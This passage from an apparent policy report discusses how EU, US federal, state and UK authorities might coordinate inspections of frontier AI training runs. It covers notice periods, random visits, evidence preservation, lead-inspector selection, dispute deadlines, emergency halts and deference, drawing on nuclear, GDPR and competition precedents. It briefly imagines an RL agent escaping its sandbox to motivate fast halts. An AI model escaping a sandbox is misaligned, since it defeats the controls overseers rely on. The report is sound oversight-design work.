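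The scheme is formally voluntary, but Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of export controls. It also reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model. An American developer might therefore have 30 days to arrange access for one federal body and 90 minutes to obey another, and neither deadline serves as notice that a run is about to start.

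DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models. This would move attention back to development. If the disclosure came before training, it could also serve as a run notification.

### How much warning other inspectors give

Older inspection regimes have set periods from a few hours to several days, and some inspectors give no warning at all.

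| Regime | Inspection | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Additional Protocol | Access to a nuclear site | 24 hours |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Access to another part of a site during a visit already under way | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases |
| Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards system | Short-notice inspection | None fixed; 48 hours or less in practice |
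| Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspection, which one state requests of another | 12 hours before arrival at the point of entry |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Plants handling "Schedule 2" chemicals, which have some commercial use | 48 hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Plants handling "Schedule 3" chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, and certain other chemical plants | 120 hours |
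| EU competition law | Inspection of a company ordered by decision | None |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation of a model | None fixed; each access request sets its own time limit |

These periods differ in when they end and who receives the notice. The 48 and 120 hours run until the inspectors reach the plant, but the 12 hours run only until they enter the country, and further steps follow before they get inside. The IAEA and chemical weapons notices go to a state, which then has to tell the operator, while Euratom notifies the operator directly. In an AI case the authority would normally notify the firm directly, so 24 hours' notice would give the firm more time than 24 hours' notice sent through a state.

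Notice periods are generally shorter where evidence is easier to remove or the material is more dangerous. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. Euratom's founding treaty does not mention advance notice, according to an article by Anne-Friederike Mildenstein in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), so Euratom's inspectors may arrive with or without notice. They announce most visits, because diverting material is technically difficult in many installations, such as power reactors. Even so, they carried out 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021.

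An engineer can delete a log or change a network setting in seconds, far less time than it takes to empty a reactor core. This is a reason for AI inspectors to give less warning than nuclear inspectors. But some of the evidence is outside the firm's control, and a visit without any preparation may achieve very little.

### What the firm needs time for, and what time destroys

A firm needs time to find the engineers who understand the run, set up accounts and a secure room, and separate its own records from its customers' records. If an inspector arrives unannounced and has to wait all day for a working login, the surprise achieves nothing. The firm may also need time to choose a safe moment to pause the run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million.

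Evidence also disappears during a notice period, sometimes without any bad intent. Many systems overwrite old logs on a schedule, so with three weeks' notice, three weeks of logs may be deleted before the inspectors arrive. Staff forget details or settle on a shared account of what happened. A firm with something to hide can also use the time to destroy evidence deliberately.

Authorities can give the firm time to prepare, with less risk of losing records, by sending two messages. In the first, they order the firm to preserve specified records at once, including any due for automatic deletion. In the second, they set the date for examining them. If a record is missing by then, the firm has to explain why. The authority must word the first message broadly, because the firm could work out what worries the inspectors from a demand to preserve, for example, the sandbox's network logs for one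 weekend.

During the run, the firm could also send the authority a cryptographic hash of each day's logs and checkpoints. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals practically nothing about the contents. Inspectors could later use the hashes to confirm that the files they receive are the originals and to spot deletions, since a deleted file would leave a hash with no match. The method can't detect a log that was false when the firm made it.

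Records held by third parties can survive a long notice period, because the firm can't alter them alone.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental and usage bills | Cloud company | How many chips the firm used, and when | None exist if the firm owns its cluster |
| Electricity metering | Utility or grid operator | When the cluster was working hard | Not what it was training |
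| Chip sales and deliveries | Chip maker or server builder | How many chips the firm bought | Chips can move or change owner |
| Traffic volumes between sites | Network operator | Whether two data centres exchanged large amounts of data | Not what the data was |
| Test reports | Outside evaluator | How a checkpoint behaved on a given date | Only what the firm let the evaluator see |

Scher and Thiergart are cautious about the second of these because they think inspectors would struggle to tell one kind of computation from another by power consumption alone, at least if the operator wanted to mislead them. The meter is still useful for checking dates. If a firm declares that a run ended on 1 June but the site drew full power until 20 June, an inspector has reason to ask what the site was running after 1 June.

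An inspector can therefore announce a visit to check a run's size and timing well ahead, and compare the firm's account with outside records. Even two hours' notice is generous for checks of sandbox settings and the automatic stop mechanism, because no third party has a record of them and the firm can repair them before anyone looks. A repair prompted by the notice makes the run safer, but the inspector never learns that the fault existed or how long it lasted.

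### What the AI Act's dialogue does to surprise

Article 92 allows the AI Office to open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting access to its model. The Office can ask about internal testing, safeguards against systemic risk and other steps the provider has taken. This helps it prepare, because an evaluator who knows how the firm logs its RL runs can ask for the right log. But the dialogue, which has no fixed time limit, also warns the firm that a request for access may follow, and the firm can tell from the questions what the Office is examining.

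The dialogue is optional, so the Office can skip it when it fears losing evidence. The formal request must still set a period for providing access. The European Commission's July regulation also requires the firm to act without undue delay within that period, but sets no minimum or maximum length. The Office could presumably allow three days in one case and three weeks in another, provided it could defend the choice.

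The same regulation may also permit something close to a surprise inspection. If a single decision required remote access for the remaining 70 days of a run and barred the firm from logging when inspectors used it, the firm would know from the start that they could look, but might not know on which days they did. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a firm could object that such long access is disproportionate to the purpose. It would also help little with the sandbox, which the Commission's right of access may not cover.

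### Visits at random

Random timing gives an inspector some of the benefit of surprise even when the firm knows the general arrangement. If visits occur at a constant average rate, and the timing of one has no effect on the next, the probability of at least one visit during a period is

1 − e^(−rate × duration)

If visits occur at random, once every 60 days on average, the probability of at least one visit during a 90-day run is 1 − e^(−90/60), or 78%. Doubling the rate to one visit every 30 days raises the probability to 95%.

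Inspecting every 60 days would guarantee at least one visit during the run, which random visits don't. But the firm would know when to be ready and could relax the day after each visit. With random visits, the chance of an inspection tomorrow is the same whether or not there was one yesterday. An authority that can't accept a 22% chance of missing a run could guarantee one visit on a randomly chosen date and add others at random.

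Visits are less likely to coincide with short faults. If a hole in a network filter stays open for ten days, and visits average one every 60 days, there is a 15% chance that at least one falls while the hole is open (1 − e^(−10/60)). At an average of one every 30 days, the chance is 28%. Physical visits frequent enough to catch most such faults would be intolerable, but remote checks are much less burdensome. An average of one remote check every three days would raise the chance to 96%.

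If an inspector who is present notices a fault only half the time, the effective rate halves, and the chance of detecting a fault that lasts the whole 90 days falls from 78% to 53%.

Several authorities can pool their visits. Two that each visit once every 60 days, on independent dates, together give the same 95% chance as a single authority visiting every 30 days. This holds only if both examine the same thing and tell each other what they find. If one checks compute logs and the other tests checkpoints, the chance for each kind of check stays at 78%, and the firm receives twice as many visits.

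An authority that picks all its visit dates in January has to keep the list secret for months. It could instead make a fresh draw every morning, with a one-in-60 chance of a visit. Over 90 days this gives almost the same 78% chance of at least one visit, and nobody can leak the date because nobody knows it until that day. The inspectors have to be ready to leave at once, so the method suits remote checks and sites near the authority's offices better than a data centre on another continent.

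### Telling the other authorities

EU competition law has a rule for notice between authorities. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) lets the European Commission inspect companies it suspects of running a cartel or abusing a dominant position. These inspections are often called dawn raids, because the company gets no warning. But the Commission must give notice "in good time" to the national competition authority of the country where the inspection will take place, and must consult that authority before adopting a decision that compels the company to submit to the inspection.

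Notice "in good time" means enough time for the national authority to arrange the help an inspection may need. Its officials must actively assist if the authority or the Commission asks, and if the company resists, the state must provide help, including police where appropriate. Some countries require a judge's permission for this help, and the Commission can arrange for an application in advance as a precaution. The regulation gives no number of hours, so the Commission can adjust the period to each case, but a national authority has little ground for complaint if it is told only the evening before.

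The rule for notice in the other direction is looser. A national authority must inform the Commission in writing before its first formal investigative step or "without delay after" it, so it can start first and tell the Commission later the same day. Other national authorities may receive the information too, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to send it to all of them.

The regulation allows fines of up to 1% of turnover for companies that refuse a compulsory inspection, give misleading answers or break an official seal, but it sets no fine for an authority that fails to notify another. The authorities have to rely on their need for each other's help. If the Commission surprised national authorities too often, they would be slower to help the next time. The rules may change. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission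 planned to propose a revision in the third quarter of 2026, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids* discusses what reform might mean for unannounced inspections. Anyone copying the notice clauses into an AI agreement should check the current text.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which all 27 member states have a representative, before evaluating a model, whereas competition law requires consulting only the authority where the inspection takes place. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the plan, a figure invented to show how the risk grows. The chance of a leak is then 2% with one recipient and 42% with 27 (1 − 0.98^27). Real leaks aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, and most representatives will never speak to the developer. But some governments will have a large investment by the developer at stake, or ministers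 who meet its executives.

An authority can reveal a surprise visit to the firm without meaning to. In the earlier example of Ireland and Ohio, UK AISI did so by postponing its own tests. An authority that notifies others of a visit should therefore tell them to keep their existing appointments with the firm and to check before changing any.

The AI Office could probably limit what the Board learns before an evaluation. Article 92 requires the Office to consult the Board first but doesn't require it to disclose the date or the system components of interest. The Office could consult the Board about a programme of evaluations for the year, then choose the timing itself. Under Euratom, the Commission similarly consults a state about an inspector before that inspector's first assignment there. That consultation covers all the inspector's later visits, so the Commission doesn't need to discuss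 their dates with the state.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes go further and leave out a partner. Mildenstein notes that the IAEA carried out some unannounced inspections in Europe by itself, without telling the European Commission beforehand, even though the two normally work closely together. This is easier for an inspectorate with its own access rights and staff, and impossible for an authority that needs local police at the door.

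For an AI training run, the plan can divide authorities by whether the inspection needs their help. Those that must supply officers, a court order or a key to the building get notice early enough to arrange it. The others get notice once the inspectors are inside or the remote session has begun, preferably within hours, so that they don't send the same engineers a conflicting demand. For example, if the AI Office were entering a company's Dublin premises to examine a chatbot, the Irish authority would get notice in advance, while Ohio's attorney general and UK AISI would get it later that day.

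When notice is late, two authorities may still choose the same week without knowing it. They can avoid this if each gives its proposed dates to a single coordinator, who replies only when dates clash. The coordinator doesn't circulate the calendar, so an authority whose dates don't clash doesn't learn the others' plans. When dates do clash, the two authorities have to learn of each other's plans, and one has to change its dates.

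## Choosing the lead inspector and settling disputes

When two authorities plan to visit in the same week, a coordinator has no basis for deciding which should move unless they have already agreed who leads. The lead also chooses what to examine and writes the first draft of the findings, so the choice of lead affects what the inspection finds as well as when it happens. A coordination plan needs a test for choosing the lead and a way to settle disagreements before the training run ends.

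### Five tests for the lead

| Test | Authority it favours | Strength | How a firm could steer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the firm is established | The one at the firm's head office | Usually gives one clear answer, close to the people who run the training | Put the head office under a lenient or understaffed authority |
| Where the chips are | The one that can enter the data centre | Quick access to machines and original logs | Rent chips elsewhere, split the run or move it |
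| Where harm would fall | The one whose public is at risk | The lead has a strong reason to be thorough | Delay or avoid a launch in a strict market |
| Who has the expertise | A testing institute such as UK AISI | Better tests and fewer basic questions for the engineers | Give early access to one institute, so that others never gain the experience |
| Who acted first | Whichever authority opened a case | No time lost on choosing | Report a problem to a friendly authority first |

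The company that trains a model in Ireland and Ohio might have its head office in California and 60% of the chips in Ohio. The first test would then point to California and the second to Ohio. The third would give no clear answer, because a model that can break into banks could do so anywhere. The fourth would favour UK AISI, which can't compel the company to do anything. The fifth would favour the AI Office if it sent the first letter.

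No single test for choosing the lead works well for a training run, so it is better to apply several in order: first which authorities can compel the firm to hand over the relevant material, then which of those have staff who can understand it, with location used only to break a tie. An authority with the power but not the skill can still lead and bring in testers, as the AI Office can by appointing outside experts. The plan could also name one lead for counting chips and another for testing checkpoints, though each extra lead adds a boundary between responsibilities where something can go unexamined.

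The authorities should choose the lead inspector when the run notification arrives and keep the same one until the run ends. Otherwise, a firm that moves its reinforcement learning to another country in week six would also change its lead inspector.

### How the GDPR picks a lead

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has used the first test since 2018. When a company handles personal data across several member states, the authority where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to identify that establishment because it determines which regulator will lead. Many large American technology companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the best-known cases.

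A contested case goes through these steps:

1. The lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If none of them does, they have to accept the draft.
3. If the lead agrees with an objection, it sends round a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again.
4. If the lead rejects an objection, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The board has a month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and can take another month if the subject is complex. After that, it has two weeks to decide by simple majority.
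5. The lead then issues the final decision, which has to follow the board's ruling.

An authority that can't wait may order urgent measures, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. It can also ask the board for an urgent binding decision, which the board must give within two weeks.

Norway's authority used this route against Meta in July 2023, when it temporarily banned the company from tracking users in Norway for behavioural advertising. It then went to the board, which in October told the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. An authority outside the lead's country got a national ban within weeks and an EEA-wide one within about three and a half months, in a dispute that had started years earlier.

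### What happened to the Irish decisions

In several large cases, the other authorities objected and the board changed the result.

| Case | What the Irish authority proposed | Outcome after the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | A fine of €30 million to €50 million | A fine of €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising (decisions announced in January 2023) | To accept that a contract with users could justify personalised advertising | Rejection of that argument; fines of €390 million in total |
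| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | A suspension of transfers, with no fine | A suspension and a fine of €1.2 billion |

The complaints in the advertising case dated from May 2018 and took more than four and a half years to resolve. The Irish authority also challenged the board's instruction to investigate further, and the EU's General Court ruled against the authority in January 2025.

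These cases show that a lead authority and its colleagues can read the same evidence very differently, and that a lead's conclusions may need an outside check. They don't show how often the Irish authority is wrong, because they reached the board only after somebody objected, and the authorities settle many cases without a vote. A larger fine also isn't always a better decision. The check has a weakness too, because the other authorities can object only once there is a draft. A lead that takes three years to write one can hold up everybody else for that long without losing a vote.

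MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* attributes the slowness mainly to differences in national procedure, long timelines and the parties' limited view of their own cases. Choosing the lead authority by where a company is established also contributed, because it put the most demanding companies under one national authority and no other authority could take over its backlog.

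### What the 2025 regulation changes

EU lawmakers responded with *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), which will apply to cases that authorities open or receive after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well it works.

The authority that receives a complaint will first work out who the lead is likely to be. It must pass the complaint on within six weeks, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and the board will settle any dispute about who should lead. The lead can't reconsider whether the complaint was admissible.

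According to Mondaq, the lead will then have 12 months in simple cases and 15 in complex ones, and can extend the deadline once. In complex cases, it must also send the other authorities a summary of the main issues before it settles its view. This deals with a fault in the old procedure, under which other authorities could learn at the draft stage that the lead had never investigated the point they cared about.

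Deadlines of this kind often achieve little, because a late decision is usually better than none. Under the recitals of the European Union regulation, missing a time limit doesn't make a later step invalid. But if the lead extends its deadline, another authority can warn it that people's rights need protection. If the lead then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the case is urgent, so the other authority doesn't have to prove urgency before ordering its own temporary measures.

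An AI agreement could copy that last rule almost unchanged, but with much shorter periods, since fifteen months (about 456 days) is enough time for five consecutive 87-day training runs. An early summary is even more useful for a training run, because the evidence may be gone by the time anyone learns from a draft decision that nobody asked for it.

### Taking the case away from the lead

Under a notice that the European Commission issued in 2004, an EU competition authority is well placed to take a case if the conduct has substantial effects in its territory and the authority can both end the infringement and gather the evidence. No rule makes an authority the lead because a company has its head office in that authority's territory. The Commission is usually best placed when the conduct affects more than three member states. The authorities try to settle any reallocation within two months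 of first notifying the network, so that a company doesn't face a new investigator late in the case.

The Commission can also take over a case by opening formal proceedings, which ends national authorities' power to apply the EU's main competition rules to it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission has to consult it first but doesn't need its consent.

In data protection, the board can correct a lead's decision but leaves the investigation with the lead. In competition law, the Commission can replace an investigator that is too slow or lacks the means. This remedy is quicker, and the possibility of replacement gives a national authority a reason to keep working. But it requires a central body with its own investigators and legal powers, which the data protection board doesn't have. It also leaves nobody to take over if the Commission is slow.

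A firm has less room to choose its regulator under the competition rules, because moving its head office doesn't change where customers pay higher prices. The test is harder to apply to a training run in progress than to a cartel that has already affected some markets, because an unfinished model has no customers and may never have any. The parts that transfer best are the questions of who can end the problem and who can get the evidence, and the early cut-off for changing the lead.

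### The Commission as sole inspector of models

For general-purpose AI models, EU lawmakers avoided having to choose a lead inspector by giving the Commission exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* notes that only the Commission can fine the providers of these models. A firm therefore gains nothing under these rules by moving to another member state.

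The arrangements for AI systems were far more complicated. The law firm CMS counted about 2,000 national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with the law, and 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Spain, Italy and Germany each chose or proposed a main authority, but none gave it sole responsibility. If one country's authority acts against a system and another's objects, the Commission decides whether the action was justified. Under the Act as first adopted, that could take six months in an ordinary case.

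CMS also expected trouble over AI agents, since a single product may combine a company's own model with software that acts on it. The 2026 Omnibus dealt with much of this by moving supervision of most such systems to the AI Office. If OpenAI trains a model and sells an agent based on it, the same office now supervises both. National authorities still supervise many systems that one company builds on another's model. An inspector in Madrid who examines a hospital's chatbot may therefore trace a fault to a training run that only the Commission can investigate under the Act.

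Even this smaller task is difficult to coordinate. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline, and that 21 had not proposed a national law to implement the Act. In March 2026, *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the states were struggling with different structures and limited capacity. Officials hoped that a single contact point in each country and more coordination at EU level would help, but saw no quick solution.

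Exclusive power also makes the Commission a single point of failure. A national authority that thinks the AI Office has missed something in a run can't take over the case or force a vote. It can raise the matter at the AI Board, but the Board only advises. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if its experts suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, as Pinto explains, but the Office still decides what to do. The courts can review what the Commission does, though probably not within 87 days.

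The European Commission's exclusive authority covers only the AI Act. The Irish Data Protection Commission can still examine the personal data in a training set, and in April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models. A plan that lists the European Commission as the only European inspector is therefore wrong whenever the data includes information about people in Europe, as it usually does.

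### The American dispute over one rulebook

The main U.S. proposal for dividing the work is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations". The largest developers would have to hire one of these organizations, which would do much of the day-to-day inspection.

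Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The audit category includes demands for access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code. A state therefore probably couldn't pass a law that let its own officials test a half-trained checkpoint for catastrophic risk.

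The July text leaves at least two problems, one of which is the word "new". California's SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, so California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a court would give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.

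The other problem is that the bill's duties start at 10^26 FLOP, but its definition of a developer in Section 9 has no compute threshold. A state could lose the power to impose these duties on a company that trains at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the bill would impose none on it.

The states would keep their general laws, so an attorney general could still serve subpoenas and sue after an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

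On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary that changes Section 9(b) to "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but that the full text hasn't been published. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

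Some of the public argument concerns an earlier version. The two sponsors' June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Section 9 of the July bill has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, complained in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and his objection applies more strongly to a permanent bar.

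### For and against a single authority

Industry usually argues for a single set of rules on grounds of cost. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it helps little in deciding who should inspect a few very large training runs.

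A stronger argument for a single authority is that a firm can't obey contradictory orders. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Inspectors could create the same kind of conflict if one told the firm to keep all its RL logs and another told it to delete any that contain personal data. With a single authority, there would also be fewer copies of the firm's secrets.

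Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that Congress could adopt the strongest state protections as a national standard and leave direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides state law where a firm can't comply with both. This would remove the contradictory orders but leave the state's other powers intact. However, a firm that receives conflicting orders has to choose between them well before a court rules.

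The best argument for parallel authority is that a lead inspector may do nothing. The federal testing institute had no permanent leader in November, while state attorneys general were already demanding OpenAI's records. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. The GDPR cases somewhat support parallel authority, since other authorities changed decisions that a single national lead would have left alone.

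The counterargument is that states have mostly acted after harm and through lawyers. These offices can subpoena logs, but none has shown that it could test a checkpoint or find a security flaw in a sandbox. Fiefia himself conceded part of this at the December debate. According to Keith, he wanted states to keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That position doesn't fit easily with his Utah bill, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state.

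For training runs, the evidence favours a federal lead inspector with state powers in reserve, provided that the federal body has the staff and authority to do the work. It does not yet fully have either, so removing state powers first would leave a gap in oversight. Federal minimum standards would preserve those powers, but they would settle only which legal duties remain in force. The Commerce Department and California could still want the same engineers on the same day, so they would also need a rule about who goes first.

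### A deadline and a decider

The GDPR's timetable is too slow for a training run. Four weeks for objections, two weeks for a revised draft and a month for the board add up to about 72 days, or 102 if the board takes its extra month. An 87-day run would be nearly over, or finished, before the authorities settled a dispute. The following periods are suggestions for a run of two to three months.

| Dispute | Time to object | Time to decide | What happens in the meantime |
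|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | 2 days after the coordinator proposes a lead | 2 days | The proposed lead orders the firm to preserve its records |
| What to inspect, or when | 1 day after the lead circulates its plan | 2 days | The lead carries out the parts nobody disputes |
| What the findings mean | 5 days after the draft findings | No joint ruling | The lead records both views, and each authority uses its own powers |
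| Whether to extend a temporary halt | Any time during the halt | Before the halt expires | The run stays paused |

An authority that objects to a plan should have to state what it would do instead. Otherwise, it could block the plan just because it dislikes the lead.

Sometimes the law already determines who decides. For example, the Commission decides which models to evaluate under the AI Act, and a coordination agreement can't change that. But the AI Office, Ohio and UK AISI have no common superior. They could appoint a panel of three people for a year at a time, before any dispute arises, to decide by majority vote. Appointing the panel after a dispute starts would use up the time available. None of the three should work for an authority in the dispute or for the developer.

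The panel could decide which authority goes first, but it couldn't give UK AISI the power to compel a firm or take away Ohio's power to sue. Its rulings would bind the authorities only because they had promised to follow them. Few public bodies can promise never to use a power the legislature gave them, but they can more plausibly promise to wait a few days before using it. If the panel misses its deadline, the lead should go ahead and any objector should be free to act for itself, much as the new GDPR rules let other authorities act when the lead is late.

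### Who may order a temporary halt

An urgent measure under the GDPR applies in only one country, but the effects of halting a training run can't be confined that way. When chips in Ireland and Ohio are adjusting the same weights, an authority with jurisdiction over only the Irish chips may stop or badly slow the whole run by halting them.

How many authorities should have to agree to halt a training run? Suppose four authorities inspect a run, and each has a 5% chance of ordering an unnecessary halt and a 60% chance of recognising a real danger if there is one. These figures are invented, and the example assumes the authorities' judgments are independent.

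| Rule | Chance of an unnecessary halt | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one authority can halt the run | 19% | 97% |
| Two must agree | 1.4% | 82% |

Authorities that read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes, which narrows the difference between the two rules. Even so, the table suggests using both in turn. Any one authority could start a short halt, but a second would have to agree to extend it. Pausing a training run costs less than most emergency orders because the firm can save a checkpoint and restart from it. At the earlier estimate of $4.8 million a day for 100,000 chips, a 72-hour pause would cost $14.4 million.

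The nearest thing to such an order so far came in August 2024, when the Irish Data Protection Commission applied to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of the data. The Commission had to go to court to get this restriction on training data, which did not stop a training run.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model for up to 45 days. It would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The firm would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow this. The firm could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last up to 90 days and need written findings, and each renewal would need new ones.

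A firm could shorten a provisional order by applying early. If it applied the day after receiving the order, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the order would lapse on day 38 unless a final order replaced it. Until then, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. One official could therefore halt an 87-day run for nearly half its schedule before a judge considered the evidence.

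Anthropic's draft bill for Congress has a different safeguard. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. This would protect developers, including Anthropic, from a hasty or political order, but it would add a step when an agent may already be outside its sandbox. Both bills would prevent other federal bodies from stopping a model on these grounds, which settles who decides but leaves no federal alternative if Commerce does nothing.

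Until a legislature acts, authorities could ask the firm to sign a commitment before the run begins. The firm would agree to pause for up to 72 hours if any authority on the list asked in writing, and to keep its logs and the latest checkpoint. The request would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the pause, and the other authorities would get a copy at once. The pause would continue after 72 hours only if a second authority or the panel agreed. If neither did, the first authority could not ask again on the same facts. The House bill also places this limit on repeated provisional orders.

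## Writing the deference rule: how far the others rely on the lead's work

Once the authorities have a lead inspector, each of the others has to decide how much of the lead's work to repeat. The less they repeat, the more likely they are to adopt the lead's mistakes, but if they repeat everything, there is little point in having a lead. A deference rule sets how much they repeat, and the amount can differ between parts of the inspection. For example, Ohio's attorney general might accept the AI Office's figure for the size of a run but still want to examine the sandbox.

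### Four strengths of deference

Suppose the AI Office is the lead inspector, examines the network filter around an RL sandbox and reports that it found no way out. Under the weakest form of deference, taking note, Ohio's attorney general reads the report and then plans an inspection as usual. With reliance and spot checks, the attorney general accepts most of the report but repeats some of the tests. Under a presumption of correctness, the attorney general treats the filter as sound unless someone produces specific evidence against it, such as a log of an agent reaching an outside website. Under full substitution, the AI Office's inspection counts as Ohio's own, so Ohio doesn't carry out another.

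The stronger the form, the more conditions it needs.

| Form | Standard the lead applied | Access to evidence | Time limit | Residual power | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking note | Any, if the report names it | The report | None needed | All powers stay as they were | At any time |
| Reliance with spot checks | Equal or stricter for the parts relied on | The report, and the records behind each sampled item | The next major stage of training | Choose the sample; inspect anything it puts in doubt | When the sample reveals a serious miss |
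| Presumption of correctness | Equal or stricter, confirmed in advance | The whole file on request | 30 days, renewable | Inspect if there is specific contrary evidence | In writing, with reasons |
| Full substitution | Equal or stricter on every point the law requires | The whole file, and a right to watch the lead at work | The end of the run at the latest | Inspect after an incident; order an urgent halt | Automatic if the lead loses access or changes its standard |

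The authorities should compare standards item by item, because one standard can be stricter than another on one point and not cover the next. For instance, the AI Office may get deeper access to a model than any American body, but its right of access may not cover the sandbox. Ohio could then defer to the AI Office's tests of the model, but would have no AI Office inspection of the sandbox to rely on.

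For the same reason, the lead should list what it did not examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that METR, in summarizing its work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, stated that the assessment didn't cover whether the model keeps to its intended goals. Another authority can see that it can't rely on METR for that question.

Because a firm can change its settings so quickly, it is safer for deference to end when something changes than to rely on a date alone. A clause for the run in Ireland and Ohio might read:

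> The attorney general will treat the AI Office's figure for the size of the run as correct if the AI Office applied the agreed counting method, compared the firm's logs with the cloud company's bills for every site, and makes the logs and bills available on request. This lasts 30 days, or until the firm adds a site or restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The attorney general may inspect at any time if there is specific evidence that the figure is wrong, and may withdraw from this clause by giving the AI Office written reasons.

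The clause covers only the size of the run. An authority can usually make such a limited promise on its own, because it is only choosing how to use its staff. Full substitution may need legislation, since an agency can't normally agree to give up a decision that the law requires it to make.

### One audit for five regulators

Medical device regulators already defer to a shared audit, though to different degrees. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking devices. They concluded that the idea was viable after a three-year pilot from 2014 to 2016, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

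The manufacturer chooses and pays a private organisation to audit it, but the five regulators jointly decide which organisations may take part. MDSAP's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that the regulators assess each organisation every year. They also observe some of its audits from start to finish to judge whether the auditor is doing the job properly. The manufacturer can't object to the individual auditor the organisation sends.

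Each regulator gives the resulting report a different weight.

| Regulator | How it uses the report | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In place of routine inspections | Inspections for cause, follow-up inspections and those tied to premarket approval |
| Canada | Requires certification under the program for a licence to sell class II, III or IV devices | The general right to a special audit |
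| Japan | To excuse a site from an on-site inspection, or replace much of the paperwork | An inspection if the report leaves doubts; some sites, such as those using human or animal tissue |
| Brazil | In place of its own inspection before certifying makers of class III and IV devices | Refusal of the report if the manufacturer failed Brazil's last inspection and lost its certification bid |
| Australia | As part of the evidence that a device meets its rules | The right to audit any manufacturer that supplies Australia |

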